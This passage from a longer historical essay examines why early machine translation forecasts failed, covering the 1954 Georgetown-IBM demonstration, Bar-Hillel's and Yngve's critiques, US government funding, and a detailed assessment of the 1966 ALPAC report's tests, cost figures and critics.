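The 1954 sentences include "TNT is produced from coal" and "Ammonite is obtained from saltpeter", which need no correction. In the space biology article, the Russian name for guinea pigs means something like "little sea pigs". Two of the four systems translated it correctly. One produced "sea SVINKI", leaving half of it in Russian. The other, which was essentially Georgetown's own later system, produced "the maritime piglets".

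But translating the article was much harder. None of the eleven sentences from 1954 has more than ten words or contains a subordinate clause. The article's opening sentence contains one, and has over 40 words in the US Air Force's version. Also, nobody had written the article with a computer's dictionary in mind.

Hutchins therefore thinks ALPAC was wrong to measure general systems against the 1954 program, which he sees as a "showcase" to attract attention and money. He is right about the comparison but a little unfair to the committee, which described the early text as "simple, or selected" and the early results as "deceptively encouraging". It added in a footnote that excellent output from such text has no practical significance and only limited theoretical significance.

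Still, the samples can't show that machine translation had become worse in ten years, although printing them together suggests it. The 1954 program would have found few of the article's words in its dictionary. A fairer test would have run the later systems on the 1954 sentences, or run old and new systems on fresh chemistry sentences of the same pattern. The comparison does support the narrower point that fluent translations of selected sentences had given very little evidence of how a system would handle an ordinary article.

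### Questions to ask of a demonstration

The 1954 case suggests asking first who chose the inputs. If the designers did, the output shows that the system can handle at least those inputs, and a spectator should hesitate to infer more. A demonstration is better evidence if an outsider chooses the inputs after the designers have stopped changing the system. It also helps to know whether anyone later selected which results to report, as IBM and the newspapers did.

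It is harder for an audience to discover what the designers excluded, because it sees only what they included. IBM disclosed the 250 words and the six rules, but nobody could tell from those figures that the vocabulary lacked the word "not". Zarechnak published his list of missing constructions 25 years later. A reporter in 1954 could have found some of them in a minute by asking for the simplest kinds of sentence that hadn't appeared, such as a question or a denial. By 1955 the limits were clear to a careful writer. Besides warning about the publicity, Ornstein (1955) wrote in *Mechanical Translation* that the system was too limited for full-scale translation, and that its designers would have to test it on samples of increasing length and complexity.

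That leaves performance on unseen material, which depends on how unfamiliar the material is. The 1954 program might well have handled a new sentence about zinc. It would have got Vladimir's political importance wrong, and could have done almost nothing with the article on space biology. A claim that a system "generalises" could refer to success on any of these, but only success on the last would have supported Dostert's forecast about whole technical fields.

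A refusal to test a system on unseen material is also informative. In September 1961 Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left Georgetown to start a company, demonstrated a system at a conference in Teddington, England. It produced excellent translations from the Soviet newspaper Pravda, but the demonstrators rejected every request to run it on other Russian texts. Hutchins concludes that this demonstration clearly involved deception, but he doesn't say that about the 1954 experiment.

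In 1957, some members of Dostert's group planned a second, better experiment, in which they would translate an ordinary Russian technical text from beginning to end. They would use general rules where they had them and improvised solutions everywhere else, and Dostert said the sample would clearly distinguish the two. Readers could then have seen how much of the translation came from rules that might work on other texts.

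## Why the forecasts failed

Dostert's deadline of January 1959 passed without the translations he had hoped for. Translation turned out to need things that nobody could yet give a computer, such as knowledge of the world and an adequate grammar. Capable people thought they had nearly finished the task because they misjudged how much progress they had made and what kind of problem they were facing, and publicity spread the mistake.

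### Ambiguity that only knowledge of the world resolves

The best-known explanation comes from *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, a short appendix to Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey. In its example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the passage continues: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into almost any other language has to choose between two words. Readers of English immediately pick the enclosure. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

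Grammar doesn't help, because both meanings of "pen" are nouns that fit the sentence equally well. Readers choose correctly because they know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. The passage doesn't mention these sizes, and no translation program of the time stored them.

Bar-Hillel's example was a reply to Weaver's idea that enough surrounding words settle the meaning of an ambiguous one. Abraham Kaplan had found some experimental support for this idea in a 1950 study for the RAND Corporation. On average, two words on either side of an ambiguous word removed nearly all the ambiguity that context could remove. Bar-Hillel accepted that context was powerful, but thought Weaver's argument held only for intelligent readers. A computer that stores a whole book has more words to work with, but it still lacks the knowledge the author expected readers to have.

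Some researchers hoped to choose between a word's meanings by checking whether related words occurred nearby. This method would correctly translate "pen" as a writing instrument in "The pen was in the inkstand". It would make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen", because the words are the same, even though "pen" there means an enclosure.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs, for example, also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing each one separately. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no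 serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

This is the weakest step in the argument. It shows that nobody could list every fact and that nobody had a good alternative in 1959, but not that no alternative was possible. Later systems refuted that stronger claim. Bar-Hillel moved between the two claims. A few paragraphs after ruling out every imaginable program, he concluded only that fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) was out of the question for the foreseeable future.

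Bar-Hillel also admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. His argument therefore counts much more against FAHQT than against Dostert's forecast, which covered only selected subjects. For technical texts, he worried instead about undetected errors. A chemistry glossary might give the right English for a Russian word nearly every time, but when it didn't, the program would print a sensible but false sentence that a post-editor would have no reason to suspect.

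The pioneers were aware of the problem. In *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) recalled knowing a dozen years earlier that computers could not have a translator's general knowledge or expertise in a subject. He had hoped they wouldn't need it, because scientists might unintentionally leave enough clues in their choice and order of words for a clever program to translate without understanding. "It could have been so," he wrote, "but it just didn't turn out this way." Relying on those clues was a reasonable gamble in 1951, and the only way to find out whether it would work was to try.

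Bar-Hillel had identified a real obstacle to FAHQT in missing knowledge, but it was not the main problem with the translations of the 1960s. Most systems ran into easier obstacles first. Two of the four systems that ALPAC sampled ended the space biology article with "countries of the world/peace" or something close to it, because the Russian word *mir* means both. The word "countries" is enough to settle that choice, so this was the kind of ambiguity that Weaver's method could handle. Another system left more than twenty words in Russian, including those for peas and beans. ALPAC thought that much of a reader's difficulty came from unnatural constructions and word order.

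### Progress that looked larger than it was

In the same appendix, Bar-Hillel used a twenty-word Russian sentence to explain why researchers thought they were nearly finished. He assumed that the dictionary gives an average of two English renderings per word, and that seven or eight of the words have only one. Multiplying the number of renderings for each word gives the number of possible English sentences, which he put at a few tens of thousands. The table shows one set of numbers that fits his description, then his own example of what a good program might achieve.

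| | Words with one rendering | Words with several | Possible English sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 8 with two, 4 with four | 2⁸ × 4⁴ = 65,536 |
| After | 16 | 4 with three | 3⁴ = 81 |

The program still has much of its work left, even though eliminating 99.9% of the possible sentences makes it sound finished. Four of the twelve words that were ambiguous at the start still are. Progress can also be measured by the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out the right sentence, since each answer can at best halve the possibilities. That number has fallen from 16 to a little over 6, so about 40% of the work of choosing remains.

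Readers need the whole sentence to be correct. Suppose a program uses the most common translation for each of four words in a sentence, and each choice is right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, all four words will be right in only 41% of sentences.

Bar-Hillel thought even this example was too generous. He estimated that no existing method could leave fewer than five or six ambiguous words in such a sentence without seriously damaging the translation, though he called this statement "rather dogmatic" and gave no measurements. If six words remained ambiguous, with three possible renderings each, there would still be 729 possible sentences, yet a researcher could report having eliminated almost 99% of the original combinations.

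The same kind of count had once made the task look impossible. In 1951, Bar-Hillel considered a German sentence of 25 words with two English equivalents each, which gives more than 33 million combinations. Numbers like that had led Reifler to despair of post-editing. Bar-Hillel tried the task and found it rather easy, as long as a machine had first handled the grammar, because an editor can usually settle a word by looking at one other word nearby, without comparing millions of sentences. The number of combinations, large or small, is a poor guide to how much work is left.

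Bar-Hillel considered the mistake a case of the "80% fallacy", a name he took from a 1955 chapter by William Bull, Charles Africa and Daniel Teichroew. People commit the fallacy when they finish 80% of a task and assume that the remaining 20% will take a quarter of the effort they have already spent. If the first part took four years, they expect to finish in one more. Bar-Hillel expected the remainder to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and thought that a few per cent could never be done. This is likely when people solve the easy cases first and the hard ones need a different method, but it isn't true of every task.

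In 1951, Bar-Hillel estimated that 10,000 well-chosen German words would cover more than 90% of the words in an average text. He disagreed with the many people who thought an intelligent editor could guess the rest, because rare words are the least predictable and carry the most information. A chemist can supply a missing "the", but not the missing name of a compound. At 90% coverage, a twenty-word sentence lacks two words on average, and if the gaps fall at random, only about one such sentence in eight has none.

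By the late 1950s, "95%" had become a slogan in the field. It stood for output that read smoothly but might be wrong, because the program printed the most frequent rendering or followed rules that usually held. Bar-Hillel considered this dangerous, since readers would have few cues to which sentences were wrong. He preferred a program that printed several renderings whenever it could not determine the right one. Such output looks worse in a demonstration, so anyone who judged systems by how smoothly their output read would have favoured those whose errors were harder to spot.

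Readers also made the systems look better than they were. Bar-Hillel attributed part of the early optimism to rough output that experts could understand because they supplied much of the meaning themselves. Lukjanow's demonstration at Georgetown had the same weakness. Her group had prepared the vocabulary and sentence structures of most of the texts. When it ran a text for which it had prepared only the vocabulary, some of the output was ungrammatical, yet readers could follow most of it. Bar-Hillel pointed out that they could also have followed a word-by-word translation, because the sample contained none of the constructions that method fails on. Without such a comparison, nobody could tell what the more elaborate program had added.

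### A scientific problem taken for an engineering one

People can estimate how long an engineering project will take if they know the method and can list the remaining work. They can't list that work if nobody knows which method will succeed. Dostert's figure of 100 rules for scientific literature makes sense only if machine translation was a project with a known method.

A 1968 Soviet review concluded that many researchers had wrongly assumed that they had solved machine translation in principle, and that organisation and large experiments with known methods were all that remained. Harry Josselson, a linguist who led the machine translation group at Wayne State University, quotes the review at length in *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960* (1971). The reviewers thought the illusion that a solution was near had done less harm than the belief that the problem was "of an 'engineering'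 nature". Researchers first had to find out how human language works, which the reviewers compared to discovering how a biological system operates.

Josselson blames the first experiments for the confusion. Because their tailor-made programs had worked, researchers concluded that practical translation needed only a bigger dictionary and more grammar. The Air Force's programme fits this description. Reifler's group in Seattle compiled about 200,000 dictionary entries for a fast photographic memory, but the two together would have produced little more than word-by-word translation.

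The review was written with fourteen years' hindsight, and some groups had treated the problem as scientific much earlier. Yngve's writings show him changing his mind as he worked. *Machines for the Translation of Languages* (Yngve, 1955) described machine translation as "looming on the near horizon" and apparently inevitable. In *The Translation of Languages by Machine* (1955), he proposed a system and hoped that scientists would welcome its output. But in *The Technical Feasibility of Translating Languages by Machine* (1957), he told electrical engineers that nobody had yet written a program that translated usefully. He explained that anyone who tried to write a good one discovered how much they still had to learn about language.

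In a November 1963 talk, Yngve said that machine translation research had come up against a "semantic barrier" (*Implications of Mechanical Translation Research*, 1964). Researchers had begun by replacing words one at a time, then looked for clues elsewhere in the sentence, and then tried to work out each sentence's grammar. The output improved, but Yngve argued that even a program that analysed the grammar would leave too much ambiguity for an adequate translation, because people leave out whatever they expect their listeners to know. He could tell his wife in one word something that he would need several paragraphs to explain to a stranger. He concluded that a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately.

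This is the same obstacle that Bar-Hillel illustrated with the box in the pen. Yngve's agreement is some evidence that the obstacle was real, because he wanted to overcome it and had spent ten years trying. It is not fully independent evidence, since he was Bar-Hillel's successor at MIT and knew his work.

Yngve also reported that experience had reversed the field's expectations about which problems would be hard. At first, researchers hoped to convey the rough meaning and thought that correct grammar and style would be too difficult. By 1963, he thought that grammar and even style were within reach and that meaning was the hard part. Experts asked in 1950 to rank the remaining problems by difficulty would have put them in the wrong order.

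Linguists had not finished describing grammar either. Yngve thought they would need many more years to describe a language's sentence structure fully enough for a computer. His colleague Arnold Satterthwait had written a program that translated Arabic, but only with a very small vocabulary and a restricted set of sentences. It could translate "The boy knows the town", but the group had not yet programmed it to translate an Arabic sentence that literally means "The town pleases the boy" as "The boy likes the town".

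Bar-Hillel was more pessimistic than Yngve about grammatical analysis by computer. In 1962, he reported that one of the best programs, running on one of the best computers, had recently needed twelve minutes to find every grammatical analysis of a 35-word sentence. That cost about $100 at commercial rates, while a human translator charged at most about $1 to translate the sentence. The programmers later cut the time to about a minute, but the program still produced several analyses, and a person or another program had to choose among them.

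Such programs produced several analyses because ordinary sentences have more possible structures than people notice. In "The chemist saw the student with the microscope", for example, either person may have the microscope. According to ALPAC, most linguists in the mid-1950s believed that nearly all ordinary sentences had only one structure, and they learned otherwise when computers applied their grammars. The Georgetown–IBM demonstration used only six rules, so nobody could have discovered this from it. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, later wrote that small experiments and miniature models of language had been "seriously deceptive".

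### Computers, text and learning

Researchers at the time knew a good deal about the limits of their machines. Bar-Hillel reported that a Harvard program running on a UNIVAC II computer could translate word by word about six times as fast as an expert translator. But an hour on the computer cost 100 times as much as an hour of the translator's time, so each word cost roughly 17 times as much. Vincent Giuliano, who worked on the program, estimated that a newer computer with a photographic memory would bring the cost close to a human translator's.

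People who counted on better hardware were partly right. But Bar-Hillel expected that cheap word-by-word output would not be enough, because turning it into a passable translation would cost nearly as much as translating from scratch.

Getting text into the computer was another known difficulty. Typists had to punch it onto cards or tape, and a mistake that a reader would hardly notice could ruin the machine's analysis. At the slower of two typing speeds Bar-Hillel found, punching cost half a cent per word, while human translation cost one to three cents. He thought a machine for reading print could be decisive. In 1966, however, ALPAC found that typing was a very minor part of the cost of the Air Force's translation system, so a print reader would not have made the system a success.

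The shortage of text mattered more because it also limited what researchers could learn about how often words follow one another in pairs, triples and longer sequences. In 1951, Bar-Hillel had named this knowledge as one of two things that might let a computer choose between meanings without human help. The other was a "learning" organ, which engineers had barely begun to develop. He estimated that German alone probably had billions of word pairs. At the end of the 1950s, RAND's collection of Russian physics and mathematics articles on punched cards, which it offered to other researchers, contained 227,752 words, and therefore fewer than 228,000 pairs, including repetitions.

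By 1962 Bar-Hillel had also dismissed learning machines, though his only real evidence was about the machines of the day. A well-known checkers program had learned to play better, but its inventor had given it the rules and a good set of strategies. It learned only how to rank the strategies. Nobody had shown that a program could discover rules for itself, let alone the rules of a language. Children learn a language from a few hundred thousand utterances, but he attributed this to an ability that had evolved in the human brain.

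A forecaster in 1960 could therefore have known that the available computers, texts and learning methods were inadequate and would have to improve a great deal before they helped. The forecaster would have found it much harder to foresee that translation systems would one day learn from enormous amounts of text. Bar-Hillel had identified the means of doing this in 1951 and still rejected them eleven years later.

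### Money, rivalry and publicity

Dostert's 1954 demonstration, which he staged to attract money, also impressed the Soviet government. Bar-Hillel says that the Soviet authorities had condemned structural linguistics, the study of language as a formal system, as bourgeois and idealistic, but that it became prestigious within weeks of the demonstration. He may have shortened the timeline, since Soviet work on machine translation began only in 1955. Each government was reacting to the other's interest, so the growth in funding was poor evidence that the method worked.

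Company publicity added to the confusion. Josselson quotes the writer James Titus, who recalled in 1967 that advertising had "glowed with promises of quick, clean translations". IBM built four translation machines with its own money and the government's, and showed one at the 1964 World's Fair. The Itek Corporation opened an automatic translation centre in New York and closed it within months. Josselson says that such publicity misled both the public and government agencies. He had a reason to blame the advertisers because he wanted research to continue, but Titus had no connection to machine translation and no such reason.

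Even a device's name could mislead people about what it did. Bar-Hillel objected to the name "The USAF Automatic Language Translator Mark I" for the photographic memory in the Air Force's system. The name suggested a machine built to translate, but the device only stored information for an ordinary computer.

People from the same companies were more careful when the government's advisers questioned them. Itek's Gilbert King told ALPAC that the company's planned "machine translation" service would provide post-edited translations. J. C. R. Licklider of IBM and Paul Garvin, who had moved from Georgetown to the Bunker-Ramo Corporation, said they would not advise their companies to start such a service.

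Failures were also harder to find than successes. Bar-Hillel complained that the MIT group was reluctant to publish incomplete results, so other groups might be repeating work that had already failed there. This reluctance was probably scientific caution, since the MIT researchers weren't selling anything. Still, outsiders read about demonstrations in the newspapers but heard little about abandoned methods.

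Incentives didn't make translation harder, but they affected which claims reached the public and probably how long the boldest ones lasted. They can't account for all the optimism, because Yngve had no product to advertise in 1955 and Bar-Hillel admitted sharing some of the early hopes. Funding also didn't always produce confident forecasts, as the cautious witnesses of 1960 showed.

### What a careful forecaster could have known

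The table separates what a forecaster could have known by 1955 from what became available by 1960 and what became clear only later.

| Cause | By 1955 | Added by 1960 | Clear only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge of the world | No method for choosing between meanings (1951) | The box in the pen | Machines could overcome the problem |
| Misleading measures of progress | Rare words carry the most information (1951); the 80% fallacy (1955) | The twenty-word sentence; the slogan "95%" | How poor ordinary output would still be in 1964 |
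| Science taken for engineering | No nearly complete grammar that a computer could use (1951) | Yngve's 1957 article; Georgetown's decision to abandon the 1954 design | How many structures ordinary sentences have |
| Limits of computers, text and learning | Inadequate storage; no word-sequence statistics (1951) | Costs per word; the size of text collections | When these would become adequate |
| Incentives | Sentences written for the demonstration; a press release | Prepared texts and secret programs | The failure of commercial services |

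Most of the information in the 1955 column was available in Bar-Hillel's 1951 survey and the book *Machine Translation of Languages* (1955), which contained both the chapter on the 80% fallacy and Dostert's account of his experiment. Together they gave good reason to doubt that computers would translate whole technical fields without human help by 1959, since nobody had an adequate grammar or a way to choose between meanings. They gave much less reason to doubt that a program might produce rough but usable translations in one narrow field.

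The right warnings are easier to pick out now than they were in 1955, when Bar-Hillel was one expert among several and Yngve thought machine translation was inevitable. A forecaster could not have chosen between them by credentials, but could have asked Yngve how a program would choose the right meaning of a particular word in an article its designers hadn't seen.

By 1960 the evidence against an early date was much stronger, and some of it required no knowledge of linguistics. Dostert's five-year forecast had failed, and so had Reifler's two-year forecast of a print reader. Short forecasts are useful because, when they fail, they give an early warning about longer forecasts from the same people.

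The evidence available in 1960 showed that no known method would produce fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) and that nobody knew how to find one that would. It did not justify Bar-Hillel's "never". A forecaster could have been confident that FAHQT would not arrive within five years, but had almost no basis for estimating whether it would take fifteen years or fifty.

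## How ALPAC judged the field and what funders did

In 1960 the agencies funding machine translation (MT) had access to the same evidence as everyone else, but they reacted to it differently. The CIA stopped funding Georgetown in 1963, while the National Science Foundation was still increasing its grants. One important backer had therefore already left the field when ALPAC's report appeared in November 1966. People still usually cite the report as the reason American funding ended, so this section examines how ALPAC reached its verdict and what funders did afterwards.

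### Government money before the report

In 1960 the House Committee on Science and Astronautics collected the agencies' own figures for spending on MT research. The agencies had spent $4.9 million in all earlier years, were spending $2.1 million in the current year, and planned to spend $3.2 million in the next. The Air Force provided about two thirds of the current year's money. These figures roughly fit Bar-Hillel's estimate of $1.5 million a year for the United States in 1958.

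The CIA funded Georgetown partly through the National Science Foundation. The Foundation gave Georgetown $100,000 in June 1956, but $65,000 of it came from the CIA, which wanted an organisation with broader responsibilities to lead the research. Over three annual grants, the CIA passed $305,000 to Georgetown through the Foundation, which added $106,600 of its own. The CIA then paid Georgetown directly, and by ALPAC's figures gave it another $1.3 million by 1963. Altogether the CIA provided about 94% of the $1.7 million that ALPAC lists for Georgetown. The Foundation's grants were therefore weak evidence that independent scientists had backed Dostert's method.

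The House committee called continued research "a must" and thought the existing funds were sufficient. It also saw merit in Georgetown's proposal for a national academy of language sciences, which would have cost about $15 million a year, seven times what all the agencies were then spending on MT. The committee conceded that nobody had enough data to say what post-edited output was worth, and treated this as a reason to start producing some. Burton Adkinson of the National Science Foundation wanted to first measure how good the machines' output was and how much human effort it took to make it usable, which ALPAC eventually did.

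The agencies that wanted translations became more cautious. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in the 1959 fiscal year to $561,000 in 1962. The CIA had proposed to spend $922,000 in the 1961 fiscal year, but ALPAC lists only a $439,000 grant for that year. The National Science Foundation, by contrast, awarded about $1.5 million to seven groups in the first half of 1964 alone. Air Force spending also jumped to $2 million in 1964, perhaps because its translation system went into full operation that February.

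ALPAC added up about ten years of spending:

| Agency | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Air Force | 9.61 |
| National Science Foundation | 6.59 |
| Army | 1.32 |
| CIA | 1.31 |
| Navy | 0.97 |
| Total | 19.81 |

ALPAC called this the best estimate available, but each agency had decided for itself what counted as MT research. ALPAC had put the total at $15 million in an earlier draft, when it called itself the NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing. The final figure leaves out the $305,000 that the CIA passed to Georgetown through the Foundation.

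Hutchins (1996) argues in *ALPAC* that American MT research may have received only $12–13 million. He points out that the reported total includes $1.4 million for Zellig Harris's work at the University of Pennsylvania, which people at the time did not consider directly related to MT, and about $200,000 for a British group, three conferences and ALPAC itself. His largest deduction is for computer equipment, which he thinks may have taken up to two thirds of the Air Force's money.

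The Air Force contracts that the House committee listed in 1960 make this plausible. IBM and Baird-Atomic, which were building the dictionary machine and the print reader, had about $2.1 million of the $3 million in contracts, though IBM also did some linguistic work. The $20 million figure is closer to what the government spent in the hope of getting MT, since the Air Force wanted the equipment for that purpose. Hutchins's figure is a better estimate of how much the government spent on research.

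### What ALPAC set out to decide

ALPAC's members were linguists, computer scientists and a psychologist. Two of them, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on MT and, according to Hutchins, had become disillusioned with its progress. The committee saw two reasons for an agency to fund research on language processing. The research could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's work, or it could promise to cut costs soon, improve performance or meet an operational need. ALPAC decided that the agencies had mostly funded MT for practical reasons, so it judged MT by whether it would soon be useful.

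ALPAC's finding that nobody had yet produced MT of general scientific text depended on its rule that edited output did not count. In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown tried to produce useful output but needed post-editors, and the result was slightly slower and more expensive than human translation. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which ran the largest American system, used post-editors too.

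This strict definition predated ALPAC. The Army's witness told Congress in 1960 that a system whose output needed any editing was only "machine aided". At the same hearings, Dostert objected that witnesses were treating revision as proof that machine output was trivial, even though every translation service he knew revised its human translators' work. He had a point, because the definition determines only whether post-edited output is called "MT", not whether it is worth buying. ALPAC investigated that question separately, and its answer was less clear-cut than its main conclusion.

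### Testing the quality of translations

John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist on the committee, designed the main test of translation quality. He chose 144 sentences at random from four passages of a Russian book, *Machine and Thought*, and took six English translations of each sentence, three by people and three by computers. He then divided the translations into six sets, each with one translation of every sentence, so that no rater saw the same sentence translated twice.

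Eighteen Harvard undergraduates with a good background in science, none of whom knew Russian, rated each translated sentence for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9. They then read a careful translation of the original and rated how much it added to what they already understood. If it added a lot, the first translation was unfaithful. Another eighteen raters, who could read scientific Russian, did the same with the original Russian sentences.

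The students gave the three human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36. The machine translations scored 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. On Carroll's scale, a 5 means that a sentence's general idea becomes clear only after considerable study. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones, but every machine translation was significantly worse on average than every human one. The fidelity ratings gave almost exactly the same ranking.

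This careful experiment leaves little doubt that unedited output was much worse than human work. It is weaker evidence of how useful that output could be to a specialist. The students read isolated sentences in random order, so they couldn't use the rest of a passage to work out a strange phrase. This probably hurt the machine translations more, because the human ones needed less working out.

ALPAC also reported a 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research, which tested how well people understood translated documents. In physics, readers of unedited machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Post-editing reduced these gaps to 11% and 13%. But in the earth sciences, post-editing hardly improved comprehension, which was still 23% lower than with human translations.

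### The trial of post-editing

To find out how much work post-editing took, ALPAC sent two excerpts from the same Russian book to a range of translators, and 23 replied. They translated one excerpt from scratch and post-edited a machine translation of the other. They averaged 8.7 words per minute on each task. Eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, and six found the two about equally hard.

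The average conceals a large difference between translators. The four fastest slowed down from 16.3 words per minute when translating to 10.4 when post-editing. The four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5. ALPAC reported this as a 37% gain, but its own averages give a gain of 60%. Some of the pattern is probably chance, since people who do unusually well or badly on one task tend to be closer to average on the next. Still, the results suggest that post-editing could have helped slower translators, and ALPAC said so in the appendix.

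The main text is more negative. It reports that post-editing took as long as translation, and quotes at length a physicist who had found it no quicker than translating from scratch. It mentions that the Foreign Technology Division's staff post-edited faster than they translated, according to the division's figures, but leaves out the gains that slower translators made in the trial. Hutchins criticises the committee for emphasising the negative side of an inconclusive study. The committee's earlier draft was even harsher, saying that post-editing took longer than translation.

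### Costs and delays

ALPAC took most of its cost figures from a 1965 study of the Foreign Technology Division by the consultants Arthur D. Little. It compared the division with the Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that sent work to specialists who translated part-time at home. ALPAC gave the Service's price per 1,000 English words. The table converts that to a price based on Russian words, using ALPAC's ratio of 1.35 English words to one Russian word.

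| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | Not given |
| Air Force post-edited machine output | $36 | 109 days on average, 44 if urgent |
| Air Force contractors | $33 | About 75 days for an average document |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | 50 pages in 15 days |
| Unedited machine output | $7.63 | Not given |

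An average document of 8,000 words spent 109 days in queues or with typists, post-editors and the people who assembled the pages. The computer translated it in little more than an hour, at about 7,600 words an hour. Page assembly accounted for 40% of the cost and post-editing for 31%.

ALPAC couldn't understand why the Air Force did not use the Joint Publications Research Service, which it said could do the work for less than half the price. That is true only if one compares the Service's $16 per 1,000 English words with the Air Force's $36 per 1,000 Russian words. After conversion to the same unit, the Service's price was still only 60% of the Air Force's. The Air Force's figure also left out overheads and equipment, so a full comparison would have favoured the Service more.

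ALPAC also called the Service's translations better. It had asked six science editors and the owner of a translation agency to rank ten documents, five from each source. The Service's documents ranked higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lowest-ranked Air Force document was an unedited draft by a human translator. The Air Force's other four documents, which were post-edited, averaged 355 points out of a possible 700, compared with 470 for the Service's five.

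The remaining option was to use machine output unedited, which saved about $14 per 1,000 Russian words compared with the Service's translations. But based on Carroll's experiment, ALPAC assumed that unedited output took twice as long to read, and put the lost time at 80 cents per reader. The saving disappeared once a document had 18 readers. One agency routinely distributed 175 copies of most of its translations, and with that many readers, unedited output would have cost a net $127 per 1,000 words.

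This calculation depends on two doubtful assumptions. If readers were only 21% slower, as the American Institutes for Research had found, the saving would have lasted until a document had roughly 65 to 85 readers. ALPAC also counted 175 copies as 175 readers, although it complained elsewhere that agencies were translating material that nobody read. If one copy in ten was read, the two methods would have cost about the same. But ALPAC's formula also left out misunderstanding, the main drawback of unedited output.

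### Whether anyone needed more translation

ALPAC's strongest practical argument was that the government already had enough translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract, used about 300 in an average month, and could have doubled its output immediately. About 500 translators were looking for work through the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. Government translators earned about $6,850 a year, while the median government scientist earned $9,000.

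The committee also followed up an earlier survey in which 45 information centres, mostly in government, had said that a lack of translators limited their work. It received 25 replies, in which nine centres clearly confirmed the problem. Seven of the nine blamed a lack of authorised posts, and only one blamed a lack of qualified people. ALPAC found it decisive that no intelligence organisation was asking for more money for human translation. Some people told the committee that analysts would have had no time to read more translations.

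This answers the 1960 claim that the United States urgently needed MT because people were translating only 7% of Russian scientific literature, but it doesn't show how much translation people would have wanted if it had been much cheaper or faster. The CIA had argued in 1960 that greater supply would create new demand. ALPAC knew of one programme that provided free translations and received five times as many requests as it could meet, but dismissed this on the grounds that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. That may be true, but MT was supposed to make translation very cheap.

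ALPAC also objected that translation was too small a business to justify expensive research. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation. Research at $2 million a year would have been reasonable if it had been likely to greatly reduce that bill soon, so the objection depends on ALPAC's judgement that success was very unlikely.

### What ALPAC recommended

ALPAC recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with the help of computers, as a science, without judging it by its foreseeable contribution to practical translation. This research could include experiments in translation. John Pierce, the chairman, suggested that the National Science Foundation spend $2.5–3 million a year on it at four or five centres, more than the $2 million a year that the government had spent on MT by ALPAC's count.

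Pierce wrote this recommendation separately, after the academy had reviewed the report. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the reviewing committee, explained that it was requested for fear that the report, "read in isolation", might end support for computational linguistics as well. Brooks passed the figure on without weighing it against the Foundation's other programmes.

ALPAC also recommended improving practical translation, with better ways to measure quality, fewer delays, studies of whether anyone read the translations, and tools to help human translators. It particularly liked a system used by the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, where a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a test with four translators, those without the glossary took 66% longer on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors. ALPAC rated translations made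 this way "excellent" in its cost comparison although Carroll hadn't tested any, so it demanded less evidence for a tool it liked than for MT.

### The critics

Josselson collected the main objections in 1971. Friedrich Krollmann, who directed the Mannheim service that ALPAC had praised, complained that the committee had compared machine output from 1964 with the work of human translators, some of them highly skilled, and had ignored later improvements. He also pointed out that only six of the report's 124 pages dealt with the state of MT. In his view, MT was meant to convey essential information, so comparing it with full human translation ignored its purpose.

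The writer James Titus also thought the report's basic weakness was old data. He reported that government research administrators met in Washington two months after its release, denied there was a surplus of translators, and said five facilities around the world were producing MT. Titus noted that the administrators were looking at their projects as they then stood, while ALPAC had used information that was probably two years old.

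The age of the data matters for the figures on cost and delay, since the Air Force's system had been fully operational for only a few months when the consultants studied it. It matters much less for the main conclusion. Troike, who directed the Center for Applied Linguistics and wanted new research, wrote in *The Future of MT* (1976) that the American systems then in use still relied on research nearly twenty years old. If MT had improved dramatically just after ALPAC collected its samples, he would have had good reason to mention it.

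Zbigniew Pankowicz of the Air Force's Rome research centre, which had funded much of the work, made the most serious accusations. In a memorandum giving his personal views, he accused ALPAC of being hostile, using obsolete facts, making distorted comparisons, and hiding evidence in MT's favour. He concluded that it had condemned MT before examining it properly.

Some evidence supports this last charge. Oettinger had told Congress in 1960 that post-editors might be better employed translating in the ordinary way, which is close to what ALPAC concluded six years later. The draft by the NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing already stated that there had been no MT of general scientific text, although the space for sample translations was still blank. However, authors often leave gaps in drafts, and by then the committee had heard from several MT researchers. Before publication it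 also corrected some figures in MT's favour, such as the average delay at the Foreign Technology Division, which it changed from about 180 days to 109.

Other critics objected to the report's narrow scope. ALPAC considered only what the American government and American scientists needed, mainly translations from Russian into English. Josselson quotes a Soviet review that said the findings might apply to the United States but did not apply to the Soviet Union. Hutchins adds that ALPAC overlooked the needs of international business. This criticism is fair when someone treats the report as a verdict on MT everywhere, though the three agencies had asked for advice about their own spending.

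Despite these objections, ALPAC's central finding holds. Unedited machine translations of general scientific text were poor, and nobody had shown how to make them good soon. Hutchins, who criticises much of the report, agrees that its scepticism was right and that the quality of the translations did not seem to justify the money spent. ALPAC's case against post-editing is weaker because it relied on one system, a small trial and some careless comparisons.

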